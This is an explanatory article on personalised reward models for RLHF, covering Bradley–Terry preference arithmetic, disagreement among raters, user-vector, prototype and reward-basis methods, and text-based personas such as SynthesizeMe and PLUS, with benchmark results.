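# Personalised reward models that reason about one user's preferences

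## Reward models and what pooled ratings leave out

A reward model scores an AI system's responses to estimate how much people will prefer one response to another. Developers use these scores in two ways. A system can draft several answers to a question and return the one with the highest score, or it can be trained on the scores over many rounds so that it learns to produce high-scoring answers by itself. This training is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting language models to human preferences. In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains against the reward model, which can score far more responses than anyone could read.

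Most reward models learn from the choices of many people. Such a pooled reward model gives a response the same score whoever is asking. A personalised reward model also uses the user history, which is one person's past choices, ratings, conversations or writing, so its score for the same response can differ between users. Some personalised models also write a reasoning chain before the score, a text that leads from the evidence about the user to the judgement. How much personalisation can help depends on what a pooled model loses, which is easiest to see in the arithmetic.

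### From choices to scores

The raw material is a long list of choices. Each entry holds a prompt, two responses, and a mark for the one that somebody preferred. Nobody supplies a number, so the numbers have to come from a statistical model, usually the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a score r and ties scores to choices like this:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

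Here sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

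Suppose ten users ask the same question and see a short answer and a long one. Eight prefer the short answer and two prefer the long one. Write g for the gap between the reward model's scores, r(short) − r(long). Fitting the model maximises 8 ln sigmoid(g) + 2 ln sigmoid(−g), and the maximum is where sigmoid(g) = 0.8, so g = ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, give the general form, in which the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of wins over losses. The model correctly predicts that a user picked at random has an 80% chance of preferring the short answer. But a system that acts on the score will give everyone the short answer, including the two users who prefer the long one. More data of the same kind won't help them, because the gap is still 1.39 with ten thousand users split in the same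 proportion.

Pooling also loses information about how strongly people prefer an answer. Suppose the eight like the short answer only a little better, by a gap of 1 in their own private scores, while the two find it nearly useless and prefer the long one by 5. Averaged over all ten, the long answer is ahead by 0.2. But a user can't choose the long answer more than 100% of the time, however strongly he feels, so the pooled choices still favour the short one about 59% to 41%, and the pooled model scores it higher. According to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), a Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited data from a mixed population would still converge on the Borda rule, which ranks responses by how often they win rather than by average benefit. The problem comes from mixing people, not from the formula itself. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points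 out that many repeated comparisons from a single set of preferences would recover the underlying scores.

### Why people's ratings differ

Splits like eight against two are common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Annotators disagreed by more than a slight preference on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which had four annotators per pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which had three to five. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the usual assumption is that one fixed preference exists and disagreement is noise around it, which would mean the two dissenters made a mistake.

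An eight-to-two split in pooled ratings could mean that all ten users lean towards short answers and each would choose one eight times out of ten. It could equally mean that eight users always choose the short answer and two never do. Knowing the user could raise a model's accuracy to 100% in the second case, but no higher than 80% in the first. Telling the two cases apart requires asking the same person again, which seldom happens. Aiyer and Shao mention a set of 240,000 votes from LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare language models, that came from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each.

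Noise, different situations and stable differences between people can all produce a split, and only stable differences call for a model of the person.

The same person's ratings can vary considerably. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called it much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Ignoring ties, people would choose the same response 68% of the time if they picked their real favourite 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). If that held generally, even a model with perfect knowledge of these users would predict only about 80% of their choices. Ten people is a small sample, but the result is roughly in line with other research. *Beyond Consensus*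 (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, cites Abercrombie and colleagues (2025), who found annotators inconsistent about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some annotators have no preference on the question but answer because the form requires it, and that others make up a preference on the spot from whatever is salient. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They advise finding out whether people have stable preferences before personalising anything to them.

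Some disagreement between raters comes from the situation. Someone who wants three sentences while cooking may want three pages at work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that people may prefer a cautious answer where safety is at stake but dislike one in casual conversation. Raters may also disagree because the prompt leaves the task open. One prompt in HelpSteer2 asks the system to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. One response describes itself as a database and the other prints a command line and waits, and both are fair readings of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found this sort of ambiguity in 20% of the split cases they analysed from MultiPref and 22% of those from HelpSteer2. More context or a clarifying question can address these disagreements without a record of who the user is.

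The remaining source of disagreement is differences that stay with a person from one occasion to the next. Preferred length is the obvious candidate. Disagreement over how much detail to include played a part in 38% of the split cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while outright errors played a part in 14% and 24% (a case could have several causes). Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste. The figures suggest this but don't prove it, because the researchers inferred the causes by reading the examples, and a dispute about length can reflect a passing mood as well as a lasting taste.

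Evidence from following the same people over time is better, but it is mixed. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) returned to 530 people who had written down two years earlier how they wanted AI systems to behave. When shown their old statements, 92.0% agreed that these still held, though people may be inclined to agree with their own words. The participants then talked to several language models without knowing which was which. One had been trained on everyone's preferences together, and another had also learned a short vector of numbers for each user. Participants chose the personalised model's first answer as their favourite in 31.8% of trials and the pooled model's in 28.5%, where chance would give 25%. After full conversations, they rated the personalised model 1.46 points higher out of 100. So people report stable wishes, but one serious attempt to use individual data gained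 very little over pooling. Kirk and colleagues' partial explanation is that people with different wishes also tend to ask different questions, so a pooled model can pick up some of the variation from the prompt alone.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) reports a more dramatic result, which probably overstates how much users' tastes differ. It ranked language models separately for each of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena (later LM Arena) and compared each personal ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.43 using Elo ratings and 0.04, or almost none, using Bradley–Terry scores. But users qualified with as few as 25 votes, and 25 votes spread over 20 models give each model only two or three appearances. Rankings based on so few votes would differ even if everyone had the same taste, and the users also asked about different topics. The two methods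 gave very different correlations from the same votes, which suggests that much of the divergence comes from how the rankings were estimated.

Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models don't reliably give similar rewards to two responses when people disagree about which is better, though a pooled model could do this without knowing the user. The gap in rewards was about as large for pairs that had split the annotators as for pairs where they had agreed, even when training kept every annotator's label instead of the majority vote. Their alternative model, which predicts a distribution of rewards instead of a single value, was better at recognising the divisive pairs. This helps in deciding when to be careful, but it doesn't show which response the current user would prefer.

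### Predicting a choice and predicting a rating

The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response the user preferred. Guessing gets 50%. Satisfaction estimation is a different task: predicting the rating that a user will give to a conversation or to part of one. Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025), in *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, work with emotional support conversations in which the person seeking help gave one to five stars after every two messages from the supporter. (Their method, CoPeR, trains a model to reason about the user's intent before it predicts the stars.)

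When a model predicts a star rating, it has no second response for comparison, so it has to get the absolute level right. A generous user gives five stars where a severe one gives three, though both might choose the same response from any pair. Generosity cancels out in the Bradley–Terry formula because it adds the same amount to both scores, but it can account for most of a star rating. Ratings and choices also don't match well within one person. The participants in PRISM-X both rated and ranked the same four conversations, and Kirk and colleagues found that the two methods gave the same favourite in only 68.8% of trials. A model's success at predicting ratings is therefore weak evidence that it can predict choices, and the reverse is also true.

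### Models that output a number and models that write

A scalar reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs only a number. A generative reward model is a language model that writes its judgement as text, which contains the score or verdict. *CAMEL* (2026) describes scalar models as efficient and stable but unable to give reasons, whereas generative models show their reasoning but use more compute with every token they write. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that the difference is orders of magnitude, with hundreds of tokens for a generative judgement compared with one for a scalar score.

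*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a good general example of a reward model that reasons before it judges, without personalisation. Given a question and two responses, the model first classifies the task. For mathematics or code, it solves the problem itself and checks both responses against its solution. For ordinary conversation, it writes a rubric of weighted criteria and compares the responses on each. It then chooses the better response.

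RM-R1 is trained in two stages, which personalised models also use. The first is supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce example texts by raising the probability of each next token. Chen and colleagues had stronger models write about 8,700 reasoning chains, each justifying the choice already on record, and fine-tuned RM-R1 on them.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. The model now writes its own chains, and each earns +1 if the final verdict matches the human choice and −1 if it doesn't. No one grades the text in between. Two algorithms for turning such rewards into updates recur in this field:

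- Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second model to predict how much reward a half-written text will earn, and strengthens the tokens that led to more than predicted. It also limits each update. In the settings of Fu and colleagues, a token gains nothing further once its probability has moved 20% in the favoured direction.
- Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which RM-R1 uses, does without the second model. It writes a group of chains for the same question and compares them with each other. If six of eight reach the right verdict, the average reward is 0.5, so the right ones stand 0.5 above it and the wrong ones 1.5 below. If all eight are right, there is nothing to learn from that question.

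Both usually include a penalty, subtracted from the reward, that grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a reference model, typically a copy from before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this distance. Without such a penalty, a model can start producing strange text that happens to get a high reward.

The 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 averaged 81.2 across three benchmarks. The same starting model, trained on the same data to give only the verdict, averaged 77.4, but it also had no reinforcement learning, so the reasoning chains may not explain the whole gap. A smaller, cleaner test used only fine-tuning, on about 9,000 examples. Training on the chains gave 79.2 and training on the answers alone gave 76.6, so the chains added 2.6 points. RM-R1 has since become a standard baseline, and *RightDiff* (2026) lists it alongside newer models that judge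 by explicit rubrics.

The advantage doesn't hold everywhere. *RMGAP* (2026) tests reward models across diverse preferences. The best scalar model there, with 8 billion parameters, reached 69.97% pairwise accuracy, while the best generative one, a general-purpose model with 235 billion parameters used as a judge, reached 69.77%. The scalar model was also far more consistent in its rankings. *RRC* (2026) reports that generative models rank responses better than scalar ones but work less well as a source of numerical reward. After a model has written out its reasoning, the probabilities behind its verdict often collapse and no longer show how much better one response is.

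For a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, RM-R1 weighted accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%, and it chose a response with fuller explanations over a bare list that contained mistakes. A nurse revising for an exam and a parent whose child has just been diagnosed might weigh those criteria differently, but RM-R1 has no input that would distinguish them.

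## Representing one user as numbers

A pooled model computes r(x, y) from a prompt x and a response y. A personalised reward model adds a third input, u, which stands for the user, and computes r(x, y, u), so it can score the same response differently for the nurse and the parent. In the main alternative to reasoning chains, u is a vector, or list of numbers. The Bradley–Terry formula still turns the gap between two scores into a predicted choice.

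Most of these methods work on embeddings. An embedding is a vector, often of several thousand numbers, that a language model computes from a text, and similar texts tend to get similar embeddings. Researchers typically use an existing language model to compute an embedding of each prompt and response, then train a much smaller network on these embeddings. The methods differ in where the numbers representing the user come from and how they affect the score.

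### Inferring a vector from a few choices

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which infers a user's vector from a few choices. The user judges two to eight pairs of responses. An encoder network turns each judged pair into a vector and then merges these vectors into a bell-shaped probability distribution over possible user vectors, written z. The model draws one z from the distribution and appends it to the embedding of a new response, and a small network outputs the score r(x, y, z).

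The encoder and the scoring network train together to maximise

E[ln P(user's choice | z)] − KL(q(z | user's choices) ‖ p(z))

The first term grows as the model predicts the user's choices better. The second is a KL penalty that grows as this user's distribution q moves further from p, a standard distribution shared by all users. The penalty discourages strong conclusions about a user based on weak evidence.

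The width of the distribution shows how uncertain the model is about the user, which helps in choosing what to ask next. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues picked the comparisons that would narrow the distribution most and needed half as many to reach the same performance. VPL also beat a pooled model when they reversed 25% of the user's choices to simulate wrong answers. When they reversed 50%, which leaves no information in the choices, VPL did about as well as the pooled model.

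Group Preference Optimization (GPO) has no single user vector. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to fill in missing scores. It takes m examples from the user, each an embedding e joined to the score s that the user gave, along with the embeddings of responses the user hasn't scored. Training maximises

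Σ ln p(sᵢ | e₁ … eₙ, s₁ … sₘ), summed over the unscored responses i = m+1 … n

The length of the user's history, m, varies at random during training, so the network learns to work from both short and long histories. Zhao and colleagues removed the information about order, so shuffling a user's history doesn't change the prediction. The network still represents the user as numbers, but it doesn't compress the history into one short list.

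Despite the name, GPO also works for individuals. Most of the tests used survey answers from 22 demographic groups in the United States and from 14 countries. In one test, though, GPO used 12 of a person's survey answers to predict their other 18, for 100 participants from each of 15 surveys. The answers were multiple-choice, so the test doesn't show how well GPO scores a page of advice.

### Placing the user among prototypes

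Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, assume that everyone's taste is a blend of a few typical ones. Their method learns K prototypes p₁ … p_K, which are points in the embedding space, and gives each user a set of weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The weighted average of the prototypes is the user's ideal point:

a_u = Σ w_k p_k

In one version, a response scores higher the closer it lies to that point:

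r(x, y, u) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a_u)‖²

Here f is a learned function that rearranges the space so that distances match people's judgements. The idea comes from the psychologist Coombs, and it suits preferences for a middle amount. Someone who likes answers of about 200 words will find 50 too few and 800 too many. A score that multiplies length by a weight can't represent this, because it always favours either the longest answer or the shortest.

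A second version lets the ideal point depend on the prompt, so that one user can want terse code and leisurely travel advice. Each prototype becomes a function g_k(x), and the score is the dot product of f(y) with Σ w_k g_k(x). (A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.)

To add a new user, PAL keeps the prototypes and f fixed and fits only the K weights. This takes more comparisons as K grows. In simulations, Chen, Rege and colleagues found that modelling several tastes could lower accuracy when each user had supplied too few comparisons. The restriction on the weights also means every user must lie between the prototypes. With two prototypes, all users lie on the line segment that joins them, and a person with more extreme tastes than either prototype is placed at the nearer end.

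### Weighting shared base rewards

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) includes a version of PAL that scores a response by the dot product of its embedding with the user's ideal point. The dot product with a weighted average equals the weighted average of the dot products, so each prototype then acts as a small reward model of its own, and the user's score is a weighted sum of theirs. That is the general form of the third family:

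r_u(x, y) = Σ w_k r_k(x, y)

All users share the base rewards r₁ … r_K, and only the weights are personal. LoRe (low-rank reward modelling) and PReF (personalisation via reward factorisation) both work this way. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, write LoRe's reward as r_u = eᵀVw_u, where e is the embedding of the prompt and response, each of the K columns of V is one base reward, and w_u holds the user's weights. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, group LoRe and PReF with PAL and VPL as methods that place each user in a low-dimensional space of preferences.

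To see how the weights change, suppose there are two base rewards, brevity and warmth. Response A is brief but cold and scores (1, 0), while response B is warm but long and scores (0, 1). A new user starts with weights (0.5, 0.5), so both responses get a total of 0.5 and the predicted chance that the user picks B is 0.50.

The user picks B. The usual loss for this choice is −ln P(B), and one gradient step of size 1 adds the following to the weights:

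(1 − P(B)) × (B − A) = 0.5 × (−1, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5)

The new weights are (0, 1). B now scores 1 and A scores 0, so the predicted chance of picking B rises to sigmoid(1), or 0.73.

If the user makes the same choice again, the step is smaller because the choice is less surprising. The weights become about (−0.27, 1.27) and the chance of B rises to 0.82. The weight on brevity is now negative, so the model would recommend the longer of two equally warm answers, even though the user may have nothing against short ones. In both choices the warmer answer was also the longer one, so we can't tell whether the user likes warmth or dislikes brevity, and the update changes both weights. A choice between two answers that differ only in length would test whether the user dislikes brevity.

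LoRe requires each user's weights to be at least zero and to add up to 1, so a base reward that raises a response's score for one user can't lower it for another. Eldagla and colleagues tested this on simulated users with opposing tastes. With a single base reward, LoRe predicted 51% of choices, about the same as guessing, while their method, which allows negative weights, predicted 89%. LoRe needed a second base reward to match that.

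### Learning where to start

The starting weights matter a great deal when the model has only a few choices to learn from. If the user in the example had started at (2, 0), the same choice of B would have moved the weights to about (1.12, 0.88), and the model would still have predicted A. *One Adapts to Any*, by Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), introduces Meta Reward Modeling, which learns starting weights from which a single step fits a user's preferences as well as possible. The method adapts a general technique called Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning.

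Training splits each user's choices into a small support set (10% in the experiments) and a larger query set. An inner step adapts the shared starting weights w₀ to the user from the support set alone:

w_u = w₀ − α ∇L_u(w₀; support set)

L_u is the loss on that user's choices, the sum of −ln P for each choice made, and α is the step size. An outer step then checks the adapted weights on the query set, which played no part in the adaptation, and changes the starting point to reduce the loss there:

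w₀ ← w₀ − β ∇ Σ_u L_u(w_u; query set)

The outer gradient is taken with respect to w₀, so it accounts for the inner step. Training therefore optimises the starting weights to predict well after one update, even if they predict less well before it. The outer step also adjusts the base rewards. For a new user, the system runs only the inner step and stores the resulting weights.

Cai and colleagues also give more weight to users whose preferences the model still predicts badly after adapting. They multiply each user's loss by sigmoid((loss − τ)/0.5), with τ set so that about half the users in a batch have losses above it. A user whose loss equals τ gets a weight of 0.5, one whose loss is 0.5 higher gets 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 lower gets 0.27. Counting only the users with the worst predictions made training less stable.

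Cai and colleagues tested their method on PRISM, a dataset of human preference judgements, by removing one part at a time. The full method was 64.8% accurate on users from training. Accuracy fell to 63.1% when they fitted each user's weights without the learned starting point, and to 64.5% when they didn't give badly predicted users extra influence.

Using more than two base rewards brought no noticeable gain. This is more likely because PRISM has only about six conversations per person, too few to estimate many weights accurately, than because people's tastes vary in only two ways.

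### What the numbers make cheap

Meta Reward Modeling, as tested, stores two weights for each user. Updating them after a new choice takes only a little arithmetic and leaves the language model unchanged. Scoring also takes little computation, because the model processes only the prompt and the response. A model that takes the user's history as text must process that too, and a long history can run to many thousands of words.

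Ma and colleagues extend this saving by reusing the internal vectors that the language model already computed for the user's profile and each response while drafting. A network of 1 to 30 million parameters turns these vectors into a score. It has under 0.4% as many parameters as the general reward models they compared it with and scores responses about ten thousand times faster.

A short vector can also lose detail. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, argue that one embedding may be too small for complex preferences and that language models may struggle to use it. They store the history in a weight matrix W inside the reward model instead. Each past choice changes the matrix by a fixed formula:

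W ← W + η v(k⁺)ᵀ − η v(k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal vectors for the chosen and rejected responses, v is a direction associated with higher reward, and η is the step size. For a new response with internal vector k, the change adds η(k⁺·k − k⁻·k)v to the layer's output. The output therefore moves towards higher reward when the new response is closer to the chosen response than to the rejected one. This keeps more detail than two weights would and still needs no gradient computation when a new user arrives.

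### What the numbers leave out

Users can't check a vector the way they could check a sentence about themselves. In the example, (0, 1) is easy to read because the base rewards have names, but base rewards learned from choices have none. If weights can be negative, the same preferences can also be written in endless ways. For example, the two base rewards could be brevity plus warmth and brevity minus warmth, instead of brevity and warmth. The weights (0.5, −0.5) on the new pair would then give every response the same score as (0, 1) on the old pair. Because the scores are the same, training on choices can't favour either version, so a single weight has no fixed meaning. A user who sees "0.5, −0.5" can't tell whether it is wrong or which number to change.

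Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* that the learned components of standard mixture reward models behave almost identically, though extra training penalties can separate them.

The other limitation is that the model can only represent preferences for things the base rewards measure. Suppose a user cares most about citations, and two answers are equally brief and equally warm but only one cites its sources. Both score (1, 0), so their totals are equal whatever the weights are, and the predicted chance of choosing the cited answer is 50%. More choices from this user wouldn't change that while the base rewards stay fixed. If cited answers happen to be longer, fitting the weights to this user's choices may even do harm, because the model could wrongly learn to favour long answers.

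In the experiments by Eldagla and colleagues, each embedding had 4,096 numbers and the number of base rewards ranged from 1 to 20. With 20 base rewards, the weights can express preferences along at most 20 independent directions out of 4,096. This limit is deliberate, because a few dozen choices are too few to estimate 4,096 weights. But the training users determine which directions the base rewards cover, so tastes that were rare among those users are the most likely to be missing.

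### Simulated users

Testing these methods properly requires data from many people who have each judged many responses, which is scarce. Poddar and colleagues call this a key limitation of their work. They built a dataset of simulated users, UF-P, from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores responses on four attributes. Each simulated user prefers whichever response scores higher on one attribute. UF-P-2 has two types of user, one for helpfulness and one for honesty, and UF-P-4 has one type for each of the four attributes.

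Poddar and colleagues then removed the pairs on which all the types agreed. The two types in UF-P-2 therefore disagree about every remaining pair, so a pooled model has almost nothing to learn. A small pooled model scored 49.8%, while VPL scored 74.8%. VPL's higher score shows that it can tell the two types apart, but the filtering makes the gap much larger than it would be among people who agree about many responses.

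PersonalLLM (Zollo et al., 2025) is a dataset of simulated users who each blend several preferences. Each user is assigned random weights over a set of existing reward models. The user's score for a response is the weighted sum of the reward models' scores, and the user prefers the highest-scoring response. This is the formula r_u = Σ w_k r_k again, so a method from the LoRe family with suitable base rewards can describe every simulated user exactly.

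Simulated users like these are easier to model than people because there is little to learn about them. In UF-P-2, the only unknown is which of two types the user belongs to, and a model that could recognise the more honest response could identify the type from a single comparison. In PersonalLLM, the unknowns are a short list of weights. Simulated users are also perfectly consistent, whereas people often choose differently when asked again. Their preferences depend only on the chosen attributes or reward models, so the problem of the missing citations never arises.

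Simulated users can also supply far more data than real people do. Chen, Rege and colleagues gave each simulated user one interest, such as art or mathematics, and had the user agree or disagree with statements about it. PAL's accuracy approached 100% once it had as many prototypes as there were interests, but each user in that experiment had answered 1,000 questions.

A reward model can score well on simulated users, such as those in UF-P-2, without understanding their preferences. Wang, Zhao and colleagues put users' past choices into the prompt of a reward model as text. On UF-P-2, this raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97% for one model and from 50% to nearly 100% for another. But when they swapped the chosen and rejected labels in the history, which should describe a user with the opposite taste, only 14% of the correct predictions changed on average across their datasets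 and models. They suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions appeared in the history. These models read the history as text, so the result doesn't show that VPL has the same fault.

Eldagla and colleagues created 60 simulated users, each with positive or negative weights on a few of ten concepts, and fitted a reward to each user. A user's own fitted reward predicted their choices with accuracy 40 percentage points higher than another user's reward did. For real users, the difference was about zero, both on PRISM and on Community Alignment, a study of 15,000 people in five countries.

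To test whether too little data per person explained the result on PRISM, the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM embeddings and repeated the experiment. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the same number of choices per person was enough to find a preference of that kind. The participants' real preferences may be weaker than the artificial one, or they may not take the form of fixed weights.

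## Describing one user in words: personas, summaries and checklists

A few sentences describing the user can replace the vector u in r(x, y, u). A language model writes them from the user history, and the reward model takes them as input with each response. For the nurse revising for an exam, the description might be "wants mechanisms and exact terms", which she could correct if it were wrong. It can also mention a taste for citations even if no base reward measures citations, though the reward model still has to recognise a well-cited answer. Unlike a vector, which works only with the network that learned it, the description can be used with any language model.

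The simplest way to describe a user in text is to paste their whole history into the prompt. But most of a long history is irrelevant to the next question, and it may lead the model to take the kind of shortcuts that Wang, Zhao and colleagues suspected. A shorter description should keep what carries over from one conversation to the next, which is hard to identify.

### SynthesizeMe: guessing at reasons and testing the guesses

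People's recorded choices don't come with reasons. If a user picked a short, friendly answer over a long, formal one, the cause could be the length, the tone or a mistake in the long answer. The method in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* guesses at the reasons and keeps the guesses that help to predict the user's other choices. It changes no model weights. Its product is a prompt, which it builds from one user's choices in four steps:

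1. A language model reads a question and two responses from the user's history, with no other information about the user. It explains which response the user might prefer and why, then picks one. If the pick is wrong, the method throws the explanation away.
2. The method repeats this ten times on random subsets of the history. Each attempt produces a set of explanations, which the model then uses to predict some choices held back for validation. The set with the best accuracy survives.
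3. The model writes a persona from the surviving explanations and the choices they explain. An automatic optimiser had already tuned the instructions for this step on other users.
4. With the persona in its prompt, the model explains the past choices again, for another ten attempts. The examples that best predict the validation choices join the persona in the finished prompt.

To judge a new pair of responses, a language model reads this prompt, reasons in writing and picks one.

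The tests in the first two steps are weak for any single user, so a persona that passes them may still be wrong about that user. There are only two responses to pick from, so a completely wrong explanation will still lead to the right pick about half the time. Validation doesn't add much when data are scarce. If a user has two validation choices, a useless set of explanations would predict both correctly a quarter of the time. The chance that at least one of ten useless sets does so is 94% (1 − 0.75¹⁰), if the attempts are independent.

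### PersonalRewardBench

Two validation choices is a realistic number for the data these methods use, most of which comes from two collections. In Chatbot Arena, visitors ask whatever they like and choose between the answers of two unnamed models. The release used here has 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users. For PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries first described in a sentence or two what they wanted from an AI system. They then each held up to six conversations with a range of models and rated the responses from 1 to 100. Some conversations were on a free topic, and others were about values or a controversial subject.

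PersonalRewardBench, which the SynthesizeMe researchers built, is a filtered version of both. PRISM participants often saw more than two responses at once, so the researchers first turned each set into all its possible pairs (four responses give six pairs). They dropped pairs whose ratings differed by less than 10%. Three filters followed:

| Pairs left (users left) | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
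| Before filtering | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| Users with at least five pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Questions on which reasonable people could disagree | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Pairs on which five language models did not all agree | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, applied the second filter and agreed with the researchers' own labels 83% of the time. For the third, five language models judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers removed pairs that all five got right or all five got wrong. This removes nonsense answers and careless clicks. It also removes the pairs that language models find easy, so a language model used as a judge will score close to 50% on what remains. Accuracy on this benchmark is therefore lower than it would be in ordinary use. One of the five filtering models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters,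 is also among the judges the researchers tested.

The researchers assigned about 40% of users to training, 10% to validation and 50% to testing, or 23, 19 and 89 people for Chatbot Arena and 280, 65 and 378 for PRISM. (The PRISM figures add up to 723, three more than the filtering count.) They also split each person's conversations by date. The first half supplies the history, the next 20% is for validation, and the model predicts the choices in the last 30%. The median Chatbot Arena user has seven pairs, which leaves one or two for validation and about two to predict. The median PRISM user has 22 pairs, but these come from only about five conversations.

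### What the persona contributed

With Llama 3.3 as the judge and no information about the user, accuracy was 56.7% on Chatbot Arena and 54.4% on PRISM. The full SynthesizeMe prompt raised this to 62.0% and 57.0%. The examples alone did just as well, at 62.0% and 57.8%. The persona alone gave 53.7% and 53.8%, slightly below the judge without user information. The margin of error is about four points on Chatbot Arena and just over one on PRISM.

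A smaller judge gained more from the persona. With a persona and no examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rose from 53.7% to 59.2% on Chatbot Arena. It wrote the persona using instructions tuned on the 70-billion-parameter model. Each additional past choice from the user added about 0.8 points on Chatbot Arena, and five choices were enough to beat the judge without personalisation. The finished prompts also worked across models, as those written by a 3-billion-parameter model still improved GPT-4o-mini's predictions.

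All of these judges were much less accurate than an ordinary pooled reward model trained on the two datasets. With 70 billion parameters, the pooled model reached 71.5% on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM. Adding personas raised its accuracy by 0.7 and 0.5 points, well within the margin of error. Its training data contained thousands of choices by similar people, including earlier choices by the test users. This suggests that knowing what Chatbot Arena visitors generally like helps predict one visitor's choices far more than a persona of that visitor does.

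The personas may be too general to help much. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each PRISM persona strongly matched what the participant had said they wanted at the start. It rated 56.1% of the personas written by the 70-billion-parameter model as strong matches. When the researchers paired personas with the wishes of a random participant, it still rated 46–47% as strong matches. A grouping of the Chatbot Arena personas also suggests they are too general, since 93 came under analytical depth and 82 under structured information, but only eight under humour.

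Asking users to check their own descriptions wouldn't necessarily reveal this problem. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 20 volunteers from LinkedIn rated summaries of themselves as job seekers and gave an average of 4.05 out of 5 for factual accuracy, but a description that fits almost everybody could earn the same rating.

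### PLUS: training the summariser on the reward model's mistakes

SynthesizeMe selects among texts that a language model already tends to write. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, train the writer instead. Their method, PLUS (Preference Learning Using Summarization), has two parts. A summariser reads the user's past conversations and writes a short summary z, and a scalar reward model reads z with each response. The summary earns a reward equal to the log of the probability that the reward model gives to the user's actual choice:

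reward(z) = ln sigmoid(r(x, y_chosen, z) − r(x, y_rejected, z))

Suppose a user likes reading about cats and chooses between a fact about cats and a fact about dogs. Given the summary "likes playful, affectionate pets", the reward model might give the cat fact a 55% chance of being chosen, so the summary gets a reward of ln 0.55, or −0.60. A summary that mentions cats might raise the chance to 95%, for a reward of −0.05. One that wrongly mentions dogs might lower it to 5%, for a reward of −3.00. Over many users, the summariser learns to include details that help prediction and to avoid confident mistakes.

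Training alternates between updating the reward model, which learns to predict choices from the current summaries, and updating the summariser with PPO. Each part is held fixed while the other trains. Reinforcement learning is necessary because there are no ideal summaries for the summariser to copy, and a summary's quality can be judged only once it is complete. Nam and colleagues chose PPO because it works well when rewards change, and the same summary can earn a different reward after each update to the reward model.

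The researchers tested PLUS on four datasets. In Pets, half of the simulated users prefer statements about cats and half prefer those about dogs. UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 are the sets of simulated users built from UltraFeedback. For PRISM, they kept about 1,000 people who had finished all six conversations, and the task was to predict their choices in conversations held out from training. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent, and every result uses a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters.

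| | Pets | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 44.2 | 58.1 | 53.5 | 59.8 |
| Pooled model that also predicts how much rewards vary | 46.2 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 61.8 |
| VPL (user vector) | 100 | 58.4 | 54.2 | 60.4 |
| Whole history in the prompt | 100 | 59.6 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| Summaries from an untrained summariser | 96.2 | 59.9 | 56.9 | 61.3 |
| PLUS | 99.8 | 69.4 | 62.1 | 62.9 |
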